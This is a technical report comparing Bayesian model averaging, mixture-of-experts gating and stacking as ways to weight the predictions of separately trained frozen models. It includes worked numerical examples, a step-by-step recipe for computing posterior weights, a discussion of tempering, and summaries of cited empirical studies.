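# Bayesian model averaging and mixture-of-experts gating for combining separately trained models

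## Two rules for weighting the predictions of trained models

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and mixture-of-experts (MoE) gating both combine the predictions of several trained models by taking a weighted average, but they set the weights differently. BMA weights each model by its posterior probability, which is the probability that the model generated the data, given a prior and the data seen so far. In standard BMA, each model's weight is the same for every query. In an MoE, a function called a gate takes the query and returns one weight per model, so a model's weight can be close to 1 for one query and 0 for another.

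The choice between these two rules arises when someone has several separately trained models, such as two medical classifiers from different hospitals or several language models from different companies. These are the candidate models, and they are called frozen models if their parameters stay unchanged while the weights are fitted. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the forecasting literature, traces the weighted average of probability forecasts back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. Mixture-of-experts gating came later, from neural network research around 1991.

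This report does not cover two related techniques. In language models such as Mistral's Mixtral, "mixture of experts" refers to layers where a gate picks a few sub-networks inside one model. Parameter averaging merges several networks into one by averaging their internal numbers. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from averaging the networks' outputs.

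### Predictive distributions, log loss and pools

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers to a query. fₖ(y|x) denotes the probability that model k gives to answer y on query x. The query might be an X-ray with two possible diagnoses, or a piece of text with tens of thousands of possible next words. For a continuous answer such as a temperature, fₖ(y|x) is a probability density, and the formulas stay the same.

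Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the answer that occurred. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.01 gives 4.6. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe the logarithmic score as proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. The likelihood of a dataset is the probability that a model gave to all the observed answers together. When this probability is a product over queries, the total log loss is minus its natural logarithm, so any statement about likelihoods can be restated in terms of log loss.

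The simplest way to merge several predictive distributions is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average:

p(y|x) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(y|x), where every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

The log-linear pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

ln p(y|x) = Σₖ wₖ ln fₖ(y|x) + constant

Neyman and Roughgarden open with a forecaster whose three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool of those numbers is 35% and the log-linear pool is about 31%. The gap widens when one model is nearly certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the forecasts are (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, the log-linear pool is about (0.03, 0.97), while the linear pool is about (0.25, 0.75). This happens because the log-linear pool averages log-odds, and 0.001 is very far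 from 0.5 on that scale, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. If even one model gives an answer probability zero, the log-linear pool does too. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear pool to a logical OR and the log-linear pool to a logical AND.

They also prove that, with equal weights, the log loss of either pool is never above the average of its members' log losses, for any query and answer. For the linear pool, this follows because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the log-linear pool, the log of the geometric average before rescaling equals the members' average log probability. These unscaled values sum to at most one, so rescaling never lowers them. The guarantee only compares a pool with the average of its members, so a pool can still have a higher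 log loss than its best member, which is why the weights matter.

### The two formulas

BMA and MoE, in their standard forms, are both linear pools. Let D be the data available for setting the weights and πₖ the prior probability of model k. BMA is then

p(y|x, D) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(y|x), with wₖ = πₖ p(D|k) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(D|j)

For a frozen model, p(D|k) is the product of the probabilities that model k gave to the observed answers. A running update produces the same weights. After each answer, it multiplies every model's current weight by the probability that model gave the answer, then rescales the weights to sum to one (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2025, *Bayesian Ensembling*).

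MoE replaces the constants with functions of the query:

p(y|x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) fₖ(y|x), where every gₖ(x) ≥ 0 and Σₖ gₖ(x) = 1

A common gate computes a score sₖ(x) for each model and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, gₖ(x) = exp(sₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)). A soft gate spreads the weight over several models, while a hard gate gives all of it to one. A hard gate for language models is usually called a router. Rushing (2025) points out in *Peirce in the Machine* that a hard gate makes the combination a piecewise function, in which one model supplies the prediction in each region of the query space.

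### The hidden variable behind each rule

BMA and MoE rest on different assumptions about how the data arose, so MoE is not simply BMA with more freedom. A bag of dice with different biases illustrates the difference. In one procedure, somebody draws a die, keeps it hidden and rolls it a hundred times. In another, somebody draws a hidden die before each of the hundred rolls and puts it back afterwards. The identity of the die is a hidden variable in both procedures, but the first has one such variable for all hundred rolls and the second has one for each roll.

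BMA corresponds to the single draw. One unknown model generated every answer in the dataset, and the probability of the data is a sum over models of products over queries:

p(D) = Σₖ πₖ Πₙ fₖ(yₙ|xₙ)

MoE corresponds to the repeated draw, with the gate supplying the odds of each draw. The University of Edinburgh's *Ensembles and model combination*, a set of course notes, describes it as a model in which each data point has its own unknown class. The probability of the data is a product over queries of sums over models:

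p(D) = Πₙ Σₖ gₖ(xₙ) fₖ(yₙ|xₙ)

Exchanging the sum and the product changes the number of terms. For two models and 100 queries, the MoE expression expands to 2¹⁰⁰ terms, one for every way of assigning the queries to the models. The BMA expression has only two terms, one for each way of assigning all 100 queries to a single model.

O'Neill and Kypraios (2014), in *Bayesian model choice via mixture distributions*, use this relation to compare models of epidemics by treating the whole dataset as one observation from a mixture of the competing models. Keller and Kamary (2017), in *Bayesian model selection and averaging via mixture model estimation*, prove that, in general, BMA gives the same posterior as a mixture model fitted to a single observation, provided that each mixture weight's prior mean equals the prior probability of its model. They illustrate this with a list of counts that all come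 from either a Poisson distribution or a geometric distribution with the same mean. The likelihood is half the product of all the Poisson probabilities plus half the product of all the geometric ones, with no terms for lists in which some counts are Poisson and others geometric.

BMA and MoE both use Bayes' rule, which is one reason they are confused. Hinton's *Mixtures of Experts*, a lecture for a neural networks course, derives the posterior probability that expert k was responsible for a given case. This is the gate's weight for k times the probability k assigned to the answer, divided by the sum of the same product over all experts. BMA's running update uses the same formula, and the result becomes the starting weight for the next query. In MoE, the result applies only to the current case, and the gate sets the starting weights again for the next query.

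Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, therefore calls BMA "soft model selection". BMA spreads its weights across the candidates only while there are too few data to show which one is right. With more data, the weights concentrate on one model, which is desirable if that model generated all the data. Minka objects to using BMA to predict better than any single model in the set can.

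Stacking is like MoE in this respect. It chooses one constant set of weights to minimise the loss of the combined prediction on held-out data. When the loss is log loss, its objective is the product of sums, with a gate that ignores the query. Two sets of constant weights can therefore come from opposite assumptions, and comparing a gate with fitted constant weights does not test BMA.

### A worked example

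Suppose queries come in two equally common types. On type A, model 1 gives the observed answer probability 0.9 and model 2 gives it 0.5. On type B, model 1 gives it 0.5 and model 2 gives it 0.8. If there are two possible answers, a probability of 0.5 is uninformative, so each model is useful on only half the queries. Model 1 is slightly better overall.

The two models start with equal prior probabilities. Each type A query multiplies the odds for model 1 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each type B query multiplies them by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so one query of each type multiplies them by 1.125. After 50 queries of each type, the odds are 1.125⁵⁰, or about 361 to 1, which gives model 1 a posterior weight of 0.997. On further queries from the same mix, BMA therefore gives the observed answer a probability of about 0.899 on type A and 0.501 on type B. Its mean log loss is about 0.399, almost the same as that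 of model 1 alone.

The best constant weight w on model 1 minimises the mean of −ln(0.5 + 0.4w) and −ln(0.8 − 0.3w). Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 0.17/0.24, or 0.708, and a loss of 0.388. A perfect gate, which always sends type A to model 1 and type B to model 2, has a loss of 0.164.

| Weighting | Weight on model 1, type A | Weight on model 1, type B | Mean log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
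| Model 2 alone | 0 | 0 | 0.458 |
| Model 1 alone | 1 | 1 | 0.399 |
| BMA after 100 queries | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.399 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.394 |
| Best constant weights | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.388 |
| Perfect gate | 1 | 0 | 0.164 |

BMA does worse here than equal weights, which need no data. More data would not help, because if the types alternate, the posterior weight on model 1 passes the best constant value of 0.708 after about eight queries of each type and keeps climbing. Bayes' rule correctly computes the probability that each model generated all the data, but it assumes that one of them did, which is false here.

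The position of the sum changes the total log loss on the same 100 queries. The sum of products, with equal prior probabilities, has a loss of 40.6 nats, while the product of sums, with equal constant weights, has a loss of 39.4 nats. Both calculations use the same models and the same half-and-half split, and differ only in their assumption about the hidden variable.

Most of the available gain, though, comes from letting the weights vary with the query. Going from BMA to the best constant weights reduces the loss by 0.011 nats per query, and going from there to the perfect gate reduces it by another 0.224. That second reduction depends on identifying the type from the query alone. Suppose a hard gate picks the better model on a fraction a of the queries of each type. When it picks the wrong model, the observed answer gets probability 0.5, so the mean loss is 0.164a + 0.693(1 − a), and the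 gate beats the best constant weights only if a is above about 0.58. At a = 0.5, which is equivalent to choosing at random, its loss is 0.429, worse than using model 1 for everything. A soft gate has a safer fallback. If nothing in the query reveals its type, the best it can do is return 0.708 every time, which is equivalent to stacking, though a gate fitted to few examples may fail to learn this.

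The form of the pool is a separate choice from the source of the weights. If the queries in the example have only two possible answers, an equally weighted log-linear pool gives the observed answer a probability of 0.75 on type A and 0.667 on type B. Its loss is 0.347, lower than any constant linear pool can reach. The example favours the log-linear pool because the answer to which the confident model assigns the higher probability occurs every time. When the other answer occurs on a type A query, the models give that answer probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The equally weighted linear pool gives it 0.30 and the log-linear pool gives it 0.25, so the log-linear pool has the higher loss.

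### Posterior weights that depend on the query

The two rules can be combined, because posterior weights can also depend on the query. BMA's weights are constant because it assumes a single generating model, but Bayes' rule itself does not require constant weights. Minka keeps the Bayesian method but places the posterior over combinations of the models instead of over the individual models. The same approach works for a gate with parameters φ. With a prior on φ, the weight of model k on query x becomes the average of gₖ(x; φ) over the posterior distribution of φ. Each query still has its own hidden choice of model, while the posterior represents uncertainty about the gate, which shrinks as data accumulate.

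*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) learns where each model does well and raises that model's weight there, using a prior that ties together the weights in different regions. With certain priors, the method reduces to ordinary stacking or to selecting a single model. *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025) also lets the weights in a Bayesian average vary with the query.

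## Computing posterior weights for models that are already trained

Statisticians developed BMA for models whose parameters are still uncertain. Analysts often select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes their inferences over-confident, as Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warn in *Bayesian model averaging*, a tutorial. BMA instead keeps all the models. When parameters are uncertain, the term p(D|k) in its weights is a marginal likelihood, which Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025) define in *CBMA* as an integral:

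p(D|k) = ∫ p(D|θ, k) p(θ|k) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters of model k, and p(θ|k) is the prior over them. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter settings, weighted by the prior. BMA in this form averages over parameter values within each model and then over the models (*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, 2017).

Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. A model that fixes the chance of heads at 0.5 gives this particular sequence a probability of 0.00098. A model that leaves the chance open gives it a probability of 0.00119 at the best setting, 0.6, but only 0.00043 when averaged over all settings from 0 to 1, because most settings fit badly. The fair-coin model's marginal likelihood is therefore 2.3 times as high, although the flexible model fits better when tuned.

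The flexible model predicts each toss from the tosses before it, and multiplying the probabilities it assigned to the ten observed outcomes gives the same marginal likelihood, 0.00043. The marginal likelihood therefore scores a model only on outcomes it has not yet learned from.

### Why the integral is unavailable for trained networks

This calculation fails for separately trained networks even if the integral can be computed, because the networks have different training sets, and marginal likelihoods for different sets of labels are not comparable. If one hospital trained its classifier on 20,000 X-rays and another on 90,000, the second marginal likelihood is a product with 70,000 more factors below one, regardless of which model is better.

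The integral would be intractable even if the models shared a training set. The difficulty remains when only a single layer is treated as uncertain, as in *Revisiting Bayesian Model Averaging in the Era of Foundation Models* (Park, 2025). A linear classifier with about 1,000 input features and 1,000 classes has around a million parameters, and sampling methods perform poorly at that size. One of the networks supplying those features has five billion parameters.

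The likelihood that a trained network assigns to its own training data can't replace the marginal likelihood. Using it would be like scoring the coin model with the probability of heads set to 0.6 after seeing the tosses, and a network that had memorised its training set would score almost perfectly.

### The recipe for frozen models

Freezing the candidates leaves one parameter setting per model, so the integral reduces to the product of probabilities given earlier, now taken over fresh answers. A network with five billion parameters no longer incurs a penalty for its size, because none of its parameters can adapt to the fresh answers. The resulting weight is the posterior probability that this network, with exactly these parameters, generated the answers.

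The computation has four steps:

1. Collect labelled queries that no developer used to train, tune or select any of the candidates. A model that has already seen the answers gives them inflated probabilities, and the product compounds the inflation. For models trained on web text, this may require queries written after the latest training cut-off.
2. Run every candidate on the same queries and sum the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. The candidates must share one set of possible answers. For continuous answers, their densities must use the same units.
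3. Add the logarithm of each model's prior probability, chosen before anyone looks at the sums. Equal priors leave the comparison unchanged.
4. Subtract the largest total from every total, exponentiate the results and divide each by their sum.

The subtraction in step 4 keeps the weights from all rounding to zero. With 5,000 answers and a mean log loss of 0.4 nats, a model's product is e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and standard double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about e⁻⁷⁴⁵ to zero. If three models have totals of −2013.2, −2010.9 and −2025.0, subtracting the largest leaves −2.3, 0 and −14.1, and the weights are 0.091, 0.909 and about 0.0000007.

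If a model assigns zero probability to even one correct answer, its posterior weight becomes zero, and later correct predictions cannot raise it. Mixing a small uniform probability into every model's predictions avoids this, but the analyst should fix the amount beforehand and use the same adjusted predictions when deploying the combination.

The product also assumes that answers are independent given the model and the queries. Twenty X-rays of one patient therefore count as twenty separate pieces of evidence, although a model that misreads one will probably misread others.

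### How fast the weights concentrate

Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two weights gives

ln(w₁/w₂) = ln(π₁/π₂) + n × (mean log loss of model 2 − mean log loss of model 1)

where n is the number of answers. The prior contributes a constant, while the data contribute a term that grows in proportion to n as long as the gap persists. A gap of 0.01 nats over 5,000 answers gives 50 nats. With equal priors, that is odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. Odds of 100 to 1 need only about 460 answers at the same gap.

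Such odds do not mean that model 1 is nearly certain to predict better in future. Suppose the difference between the two models' log losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across queries. Over 5,000 independent queries, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.007 nats, so a measured gap of 0.01 nats is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. By this test, either model could still have the lower expected loss.

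The two calculations measure different things, because the posterior assumes that one of the two models generated every answer. If model 1 were the true source and the differences were roughly normal, a standard deviation of 0.5 would normally come with a gap of about 0.125 nats, half the variance. A gap of only 0.01 with that standard deviation therefore suggests that neither model is the true source.

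If two false models are equally good on average, their log odds follow a random walk. With the same standard deviation, the log odds will typically be about 35 nats from zero after 5,000 queries, so almost all the posterior weight will be on one model, selected by chance. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) cites theoretical and empirical work showing this kind of collapse among models with similar predictive performance.

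BMA can put nearly all its weight on one model even when the dataset is small. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical programs for each of three tasks: predicting US counties' annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. They discarded duplicates and programs that failed to run, then fitted the rest to data from 20 counties. The weights came from standard marginal likelihoods, since the candidates were not frozen networks. BMA gave its top program a weight of 1.000 for both hurricanes and floods, and 0.998 for wildfires.

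A form of stacking that penalizes moving far from the BMA weights divided the weight among two or three programs. For wildfires, it put 0.334 on the program with the highest BMA weight and 0.666 on another. The log scores on ten held-out counties were almost identical, at −177.922 for BMA and −177.897 for stacking. BMA's near-certain weights did not make the predictions noticeably worse here, though ten counties per task are too few to detect a modest difference.

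### A guarantee relative to the best candidate

Concentration has a useful side, which is that BMA can never fall far behind its best candidate in total log loss. Let Lₖ be the total log loss of model k over a sequence of answers, and let BMA predict each answer using weights computed from the earlier ones. Write Sₙ for the sum over models of the prior times the product of the first n probabilities. BMA's prediction for answer n is then Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁. When these ratios are multiplied together, everything cancels except the final sum, so

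total log loss of BMA = −ln Σⱼ πⱼ exp(−Lⱼ) ≤ Lₖ + ln(1/πₖ)

The inequality holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. It applies to every candidate k and any sequence of answers, whether or not any candidate is true. In the two-model example, BMA's total of 40.6 nats exceeds model 1's 39.9 by 0.69, almost exactly ln 2. With 1,000 candidates of equal prior probability, BMA's total can exceed any candidate's by at most 6.9 nats, or 0.0014 nats per answer over 5,000 answers.

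The bound compares BMA only with single candidates, not with the best constant weights or a perfect gate. It also concerns log loss, so it gives no guarantee about how often the most probable answer is correct.

It also does not cover weights that are computed once and never updated. If the queries change and a different model becomes better, fixed weights will still favour the old one. Even the running update can respond slowly. A model with a 50-nat lead that starts to lose by 0.01 nats per answer will keep the larger weight for another 5,000 answers.

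Park quotes a different guarantee, that the expected log loss of BMA is no higher than that of any candidate. This expectation is over answers drawn from BMA's own predictive distribution, so the result assumes that the average is correct. Any predictive distribution satisfies the same inequality when the answers are drawn from it. Park also interprets the lemma as showing that the averaged prediction has no more entropy than any single model's prediction, but this does not follow. Averaging (0.9, 0.1) with (0.1, 0.9) gives (0.5, 0.5), which raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats.

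### Tempering

Tempering slows the concentration by raising each likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, making model k's weight proportional to πₖ exp(−βLₖ). With equal priors, this multiplies the log odds by β. At β = 0.1, the odds of 361 to 1 in the two-model example become about 1.8 to 1, or a weight of 0.643 on model 1. The mean log loss on further queries is then 0.389, almost as low as with the best constant weights.

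The good result depends on the amount of data as well as on β. After 1,000 queries from the same mix, the tempered odds are back at 361 to 1. A fixed β counts each answer as a fraction of an answer, which delays concentration but doesn't prevent it. To prevent concentration, β has to shrink as the data grow, for example by setting β = m/n so that n answers always count as m. A small m can also roughly correct for correlated answers, such as the twenty X-rays of one patient.

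Tempered weights are no longer the posterior probabilities that the candidates generated the data under the original model. If one candidate did generate the data, tempered weights also take longer to concentrate on it. A weaker form of the guarantee still holds. Raising probabilities to the power β and then averaging them never gives a larger result than averaging them first and then raising the average to that power. Repeating the cancellation above with this inequality gives a maximum excess of ln(1/πₖ)/β. For two equally probable models at β = 0.1, that is 6.9 nats, compared with 0.69 without tempering.

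Bayes' rule does not determine the right β when all the models are false. Choosing β by held-out log loss is reasonable, but the weights then depend on how well the combination predicts, which is the criterion stacking uses directly.

### Models that return text without probabilities

The recipe needs a probability for each correct answer, but many language models return only text. The user can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. With 50 samples, an answer that never appears might have a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, a difference of 4.6 nats in log probability. The count is zero in either case, so the weights may depend on the small amount that the user adds to avoid zeros. The user can also prompt the model for its probabilities, but these may be poorly calibrated. If they are, it is sensible to fit a correction on separate labelled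 data before computing the weights.

A third approach treats each model's reliability as an unknown parameter. For yes/no questions, suppose model k's answer is correct with a constant probability a, and every value of a from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. The marginal likelihood of s correct and f wrong answers is then

∫ aˢ(1 − a)ᶠ da = s! f! / (s + f + 1)!

The textbook integral appears again, but it is easy to compute because it has only one parameter. If one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and another gets 70, the odds are about 55,000 to 1 in favour of the first. This shortcut discards information about which questions each model does poorly on, and its weights concentrate on one model as fast as the full method's.

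Reducing a model's distribution to its top label can also discard much of the information a combination could use. Gah and Owusu (2026), in *Representation Before Weighting*, combined two frozen vision models that label points in 3D scans of rooms, with 200 possible classes. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions, balancing common and less common classes. On 156 held-out scenes, averaging only the models' top labels scored 28.47, while averaging their full distributions scored 34.87. Keeping each model's 20 most probable classes scored slightly higher, at 35.49. The models were weighted equally, so these results show the effect of discarding probabilities but don't test posterior weights.

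### Equal weights for networks trained on the same data

Equal weights can approximate BMA when the candidates are repeated runs of one training procedure. For a single network architecture with parameters θ, the Bayesian prediction is an average over the posterior distribution of θ given the training data. If we could draw ten parameter settings from that posterior, each would get a weight of 1/10, because more probable settings would already appear more often in the draws.

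Ordinary training does not sample from the posterior, but runs that start from different random parameters often reach different solutions. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), a study of storm forecasting, describes an ensemble of such runs as directly approximating the Bayesian predictive distribution by exploring several solutions. The approximation is rough because the runs need not reach those solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

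Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, tested the idea on networks that predict missing labels in tables. Developers pretrain such a network on many synthetic datasets. It can then take a new labelled table as input and predict labels for further rows without more training. The team averaged eight separately pretrained copies of TabICLv2, or four for its largest version, on 30 real classification datasets. The equal-weight ensembles consistently improved on their average member. Two methods that approximate the posterior over parameters more directly, through sampling and variational learning, added little.

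Hülskamp and colleagues also show that the improvement comes from disagreement among the members. The members' average error, measured as divergence from the true predictive distribution, equals the error of their equal-weight average prediction plus a gain that is zero only when they agree. Averaging therefore removes the part of the error that differs between runs and leaves the part they share.

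Weighting the members of such an ensemble by the frozen-model posterior would usually undo the averaging. If two runs differ by 0.002 nats in mean log loss over 5,000 fresh answers, the odds between them are about 22,000 to 1, so the better run gets almost all the weight. The frozen-model posterior represents uncertainty about which fixed network generated the fresh answers, while the equal-weight ensemble represents uncertainty about parameters after training. The two sets of weights can therefore be very different, though both methods are called BMA.

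Davidson and Fan, in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, expected this kind of averaging to help most when the data leave the best model uncertain. They flipped 20% of the training labels in five standard datasets and approximated BMA by averaging 30 randomly constructed decision trees. On all five datasets, the average had a lower error than bagging, which takes a vote among trees fitted to resampled data. On a credit dataset, the error was 30.6% for the average and 34.3% for bagging. Because the trees had equal weights, this too is evidence for averaging under uncertainty, but not for posterior weights computed by the frozen-model recipe.

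None of this justifies equal weights for models from different companies. Averaging such models may still work well, but they are not repeated draws from one posterior, and how many similar models are included depends on what was available. Under equal weights, adding five near-copies of one model would give its predictions about six times the weight of any other model's.

### Tests on frozen foundation models

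It is hard to tell from names alone which studies apply posterior weights to frozen foundation models (large pretrained models that serve many tasks). *An Auto-Scaling Approach for Serverless Environments Based on a Multi-Expert Consensus Mechanism* (2026) computes its "Bayesian-inspired" weights as a softmax of validation performance. Whether these resemble a posterior depends on the measure of performance. With equal priors, a softmax of total log probabilities is exactly the posterior, and a softmax of mean log probabilities is the tempered version with β = 1/n. A softmax of accuracies is neither, and it would give models with accuracies of 95% and 85% almost equal weights, 0.525 and 0.475.

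*ANCHOR* (2026), a method for estimating probabilities with language models, approximates each model's marginal likelihood by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to two competing outcomes. If those are the only outcomes, the product is largest when the model assigns 0.5 to each. A model that does so would then get nearly three times the weight of a model that assigns 0.9 to one outcome and 0.1 to the other, whichever outcome occurred. The paper describes the product as only an approximation to the marginal likelihood, which would take too much computation to calculate.

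Gah and Owusu cite the BMA literature but do not compute posterior weights. They compare equal weights with weights based on several measures of reliability, and with geometric averaging, the equal-weight form of the log-linear pool. Equal weights scored 34.87, slightly above weights based on calibration (34.51) and overall reliability (34.38). Weights that varied from point to point, as a gate's do, scored 27.80, or 33.25 without a step that set low reliabilities to zero. Equal-weight geometric averaging scored higher than all of these, at 36.16. One of the two models gives some classes a probability of exactly zero, so the frozen-model recipe would reduce its posterior weight to zero at the first labelled point where the true class was one of them.

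Park comes much closer to a direct test, using up to eight frozen image models from OpenCLIP, an open collection of networks trained on images and captions. Park adds a linear classifier to each model and fits it to the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1K, a standard test of image recognition. Park treats only the classifier's parameters as uncertain and estimates the integral over them with the Laplace approximation, which replaces their posterior with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the best fit. The estimate depends on the fitted classifier's likelihood, the size of its parameters and the curvature of the likelihood around them. Park gives the models equal priors and compares the resulting posterior weights with equal weights on the same fitted classifiers.

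| Test set | Equal weights, accuracy (%) | Approximate posterior weights, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 87.72 | 89.23 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 81.53 | 81.98 |
| ImageNet-R | 95.97 | 94.84 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 71.23 | 73.72 |
| ImageNet-A | 83.85 | 87.02 |
| ObjectNet | 75.37 | 75.78 |

Posterior weighting did better than equal weighting on five of the six sets. Park attributes the loss on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of objects, to its distance from the training images. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the gains on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A were larger than on ImageNet-1K. The results show that informed weights can beat equal ones, but not that posterior weights beat stacking or a gate.

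Park identifies two of the models as having the highest posterior weights. If both had substantial weight, their log marginal likelihoods could differ by only a few nats in total, or a few millionths of a nat per training image. Two different networks would rarely have likelihoods this close, so the approximation may have affected how the weight was divided.

For cases without labels, Park proposes choosing constant weights that make the combined predictions as certain as possible. Combining the models' original predictions with those of the fitted classifiers in this way scored 89.24% on ImageNet-1K, almost the same as the posterior weights, and 96.35% on ImageNet-R. These weights are not posterior probabilities, and they could favor a model that is confidently wrong. The set of candidates was also larger than the one used with the posterior weights, so the comparison does not isolate the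 effect of the weighting rule.

Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, uses related Bayesian quantities to choose one saved version of a network to adapt later, not to average several. The ideal criterion measures how many good solutions for the new task lie near each version, so computing it requires data from that task. Wei proposes a substitute that needs only the pretraining data and shows that it is reliable under certain conditions. The frozen-model recipe has no such substitute, because its weights depend on the answers to the queries the user wants predictions for.

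## Fitting constant weights when no candidate is right everywhere

A set of candidate models is M-closed if one of them is the process that generated the data, and M-open if none of them is. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, also describe an intermediate class, M-complete, where a true model exists outside the set but the analyst prefers the simpler candidates. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, keep the name M-open for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model. Whether the set contains the true process matters most for choosing weights, so M-open here means only that it does not.

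Combining separately trained models is almost always an M-open problem, meaning that none of the candidates is the true model. For example, two hospitals' X-ray classifiers may both be useful even though neither gives the true probability of each diagnosis. In this setting, as data accumulate, BMA concentrates on the candidate with the lowest expected log loss, even if a mixture of candidates would predict better.

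### Evidence that BMA is not a combination method

Minka illustrates the problem with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and to class "x" otherwise. Each candidate model is a single circle that predicts "o" inside and "x" outside. An equal vote among the three is always right. As the training set grows, however, BMA moves its weight onto the topmost circle, which makes slightly fewer errors than the others, so BMA's accuracy on test points falls. Even if the candidates had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA would eventually put all its weight on the better one.

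However, the example counts against BMA only when data are plentiful. Davidson and Fan point out that with only a few points, BMA gives the three circles roughly equal weights, which is the best possible vote. They add that a method free to choose any combination might drop one of the circles by chance.

Minka was responding to Domingos (2000), whose *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* found that BMA had consistently higher error rates than other ways of combining classifiers. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the accuracies on 26 datasets. BMA averaged 76.55%, slightly below a single model at 76.89%, while bagging averaged 78.68%. Bagging beat BMA on 19 datasets, lost on five and tied on two.

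Domingos blamed overfitting, whereas Minka suspected that the candidates were wrong. More data would help to distinguish these explanations. The problem should shrink as the sample grows if BMA favours a model that fits the sample by luck, but more data will make BMA worse if the best prediction needs several models, as with the circles. The fresh answers in the frozen-model recipe remove any credit for memorisation, but they don't fix candidates that are wrong.

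*Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (Clarke, 2003) uses simulated data so that the true process is known. In the opening example, the candidates are three linear regressions, each with three explanatory variables that the others lack. Clarke generated 100 observations from each of four true processes and measured error as the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

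| True process | BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| One of the candidates | 0.03 | 0.043 |
| Variables from all three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Variables from two candidates and one that no candidate has | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Variables from one candidate and two that no candidate has | 0.54 | 0.57 |

BMA won when a candidate was true, as expected. It also won narrowly in the last row, where the set was M-open. Clarke argues that this happened because the two missing variables acted like extra noise, and no combination of the candidates could have recovered them. BMA also did well when the candidates included every subset of four variables and the true process differed from them by a single product of two variables. Even when the set is M-open, therefore, stacking can win only if some combination of the candidates comes closer to the truth than the best candidate does.

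Clarke's largest gains for stacking overstate what it can do for probabilities. In one test with six candidates, the risk was 1.61 for BMA, 0.56 for stacking with unrestricted weights, and 1.03 for stacking with non-negative weights that sum to one. Le and Clarke explain that the restriction can hurt when two regressions each capture a separate part of a sum. The best prediction adds them in full, while weights of one half each give a prediction half the proper size. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) likewise reports that dropping the sum-to-one requirement might improve predictions. A linear pool of probabilities must keep that requirement, because weights that sum to two would give probabilities that also sum to two.

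### Stacking step by step

Clarke's version of stacking minimises the squared error of point predictions. Yao and colleagues extend the method to predictive distributions and recommend log loss as the criterion. For frozen models it has three steps:

1. Run every candidate on fresh labelled queries, as for posterior weights, and record the probability fₖ(yₙ|xₙ) that each model k gave to the correct answer on each query n. The result is a table with one row per query and one column per model.
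2. Find the weights that maximise the mean of ln Σₖ wₖ fₖ(yₙ|xₙ) over the queries. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, a set of allowed values known as the simplex.
3. Check that the optimiser has converged, that the weights are stable when computed from different subsets of the queries, and that the combination does well on further queries that played no part in fitting them.

The function in step 2 is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. A simple algorithm starts from equal weights. For each query, it divides the probability each model gave to the correct answer by the probability the current pool gave to it. It then multiplies each model's weight by the mean of that model's ratios, and repeats. The weights always sum to one without rescaling. At the solution, every model with a positive weight has a mean ratio of exactly 1, and no model with zero weight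 has a mean ratio above 1, so convergence can be tested directly by checking these ratios.

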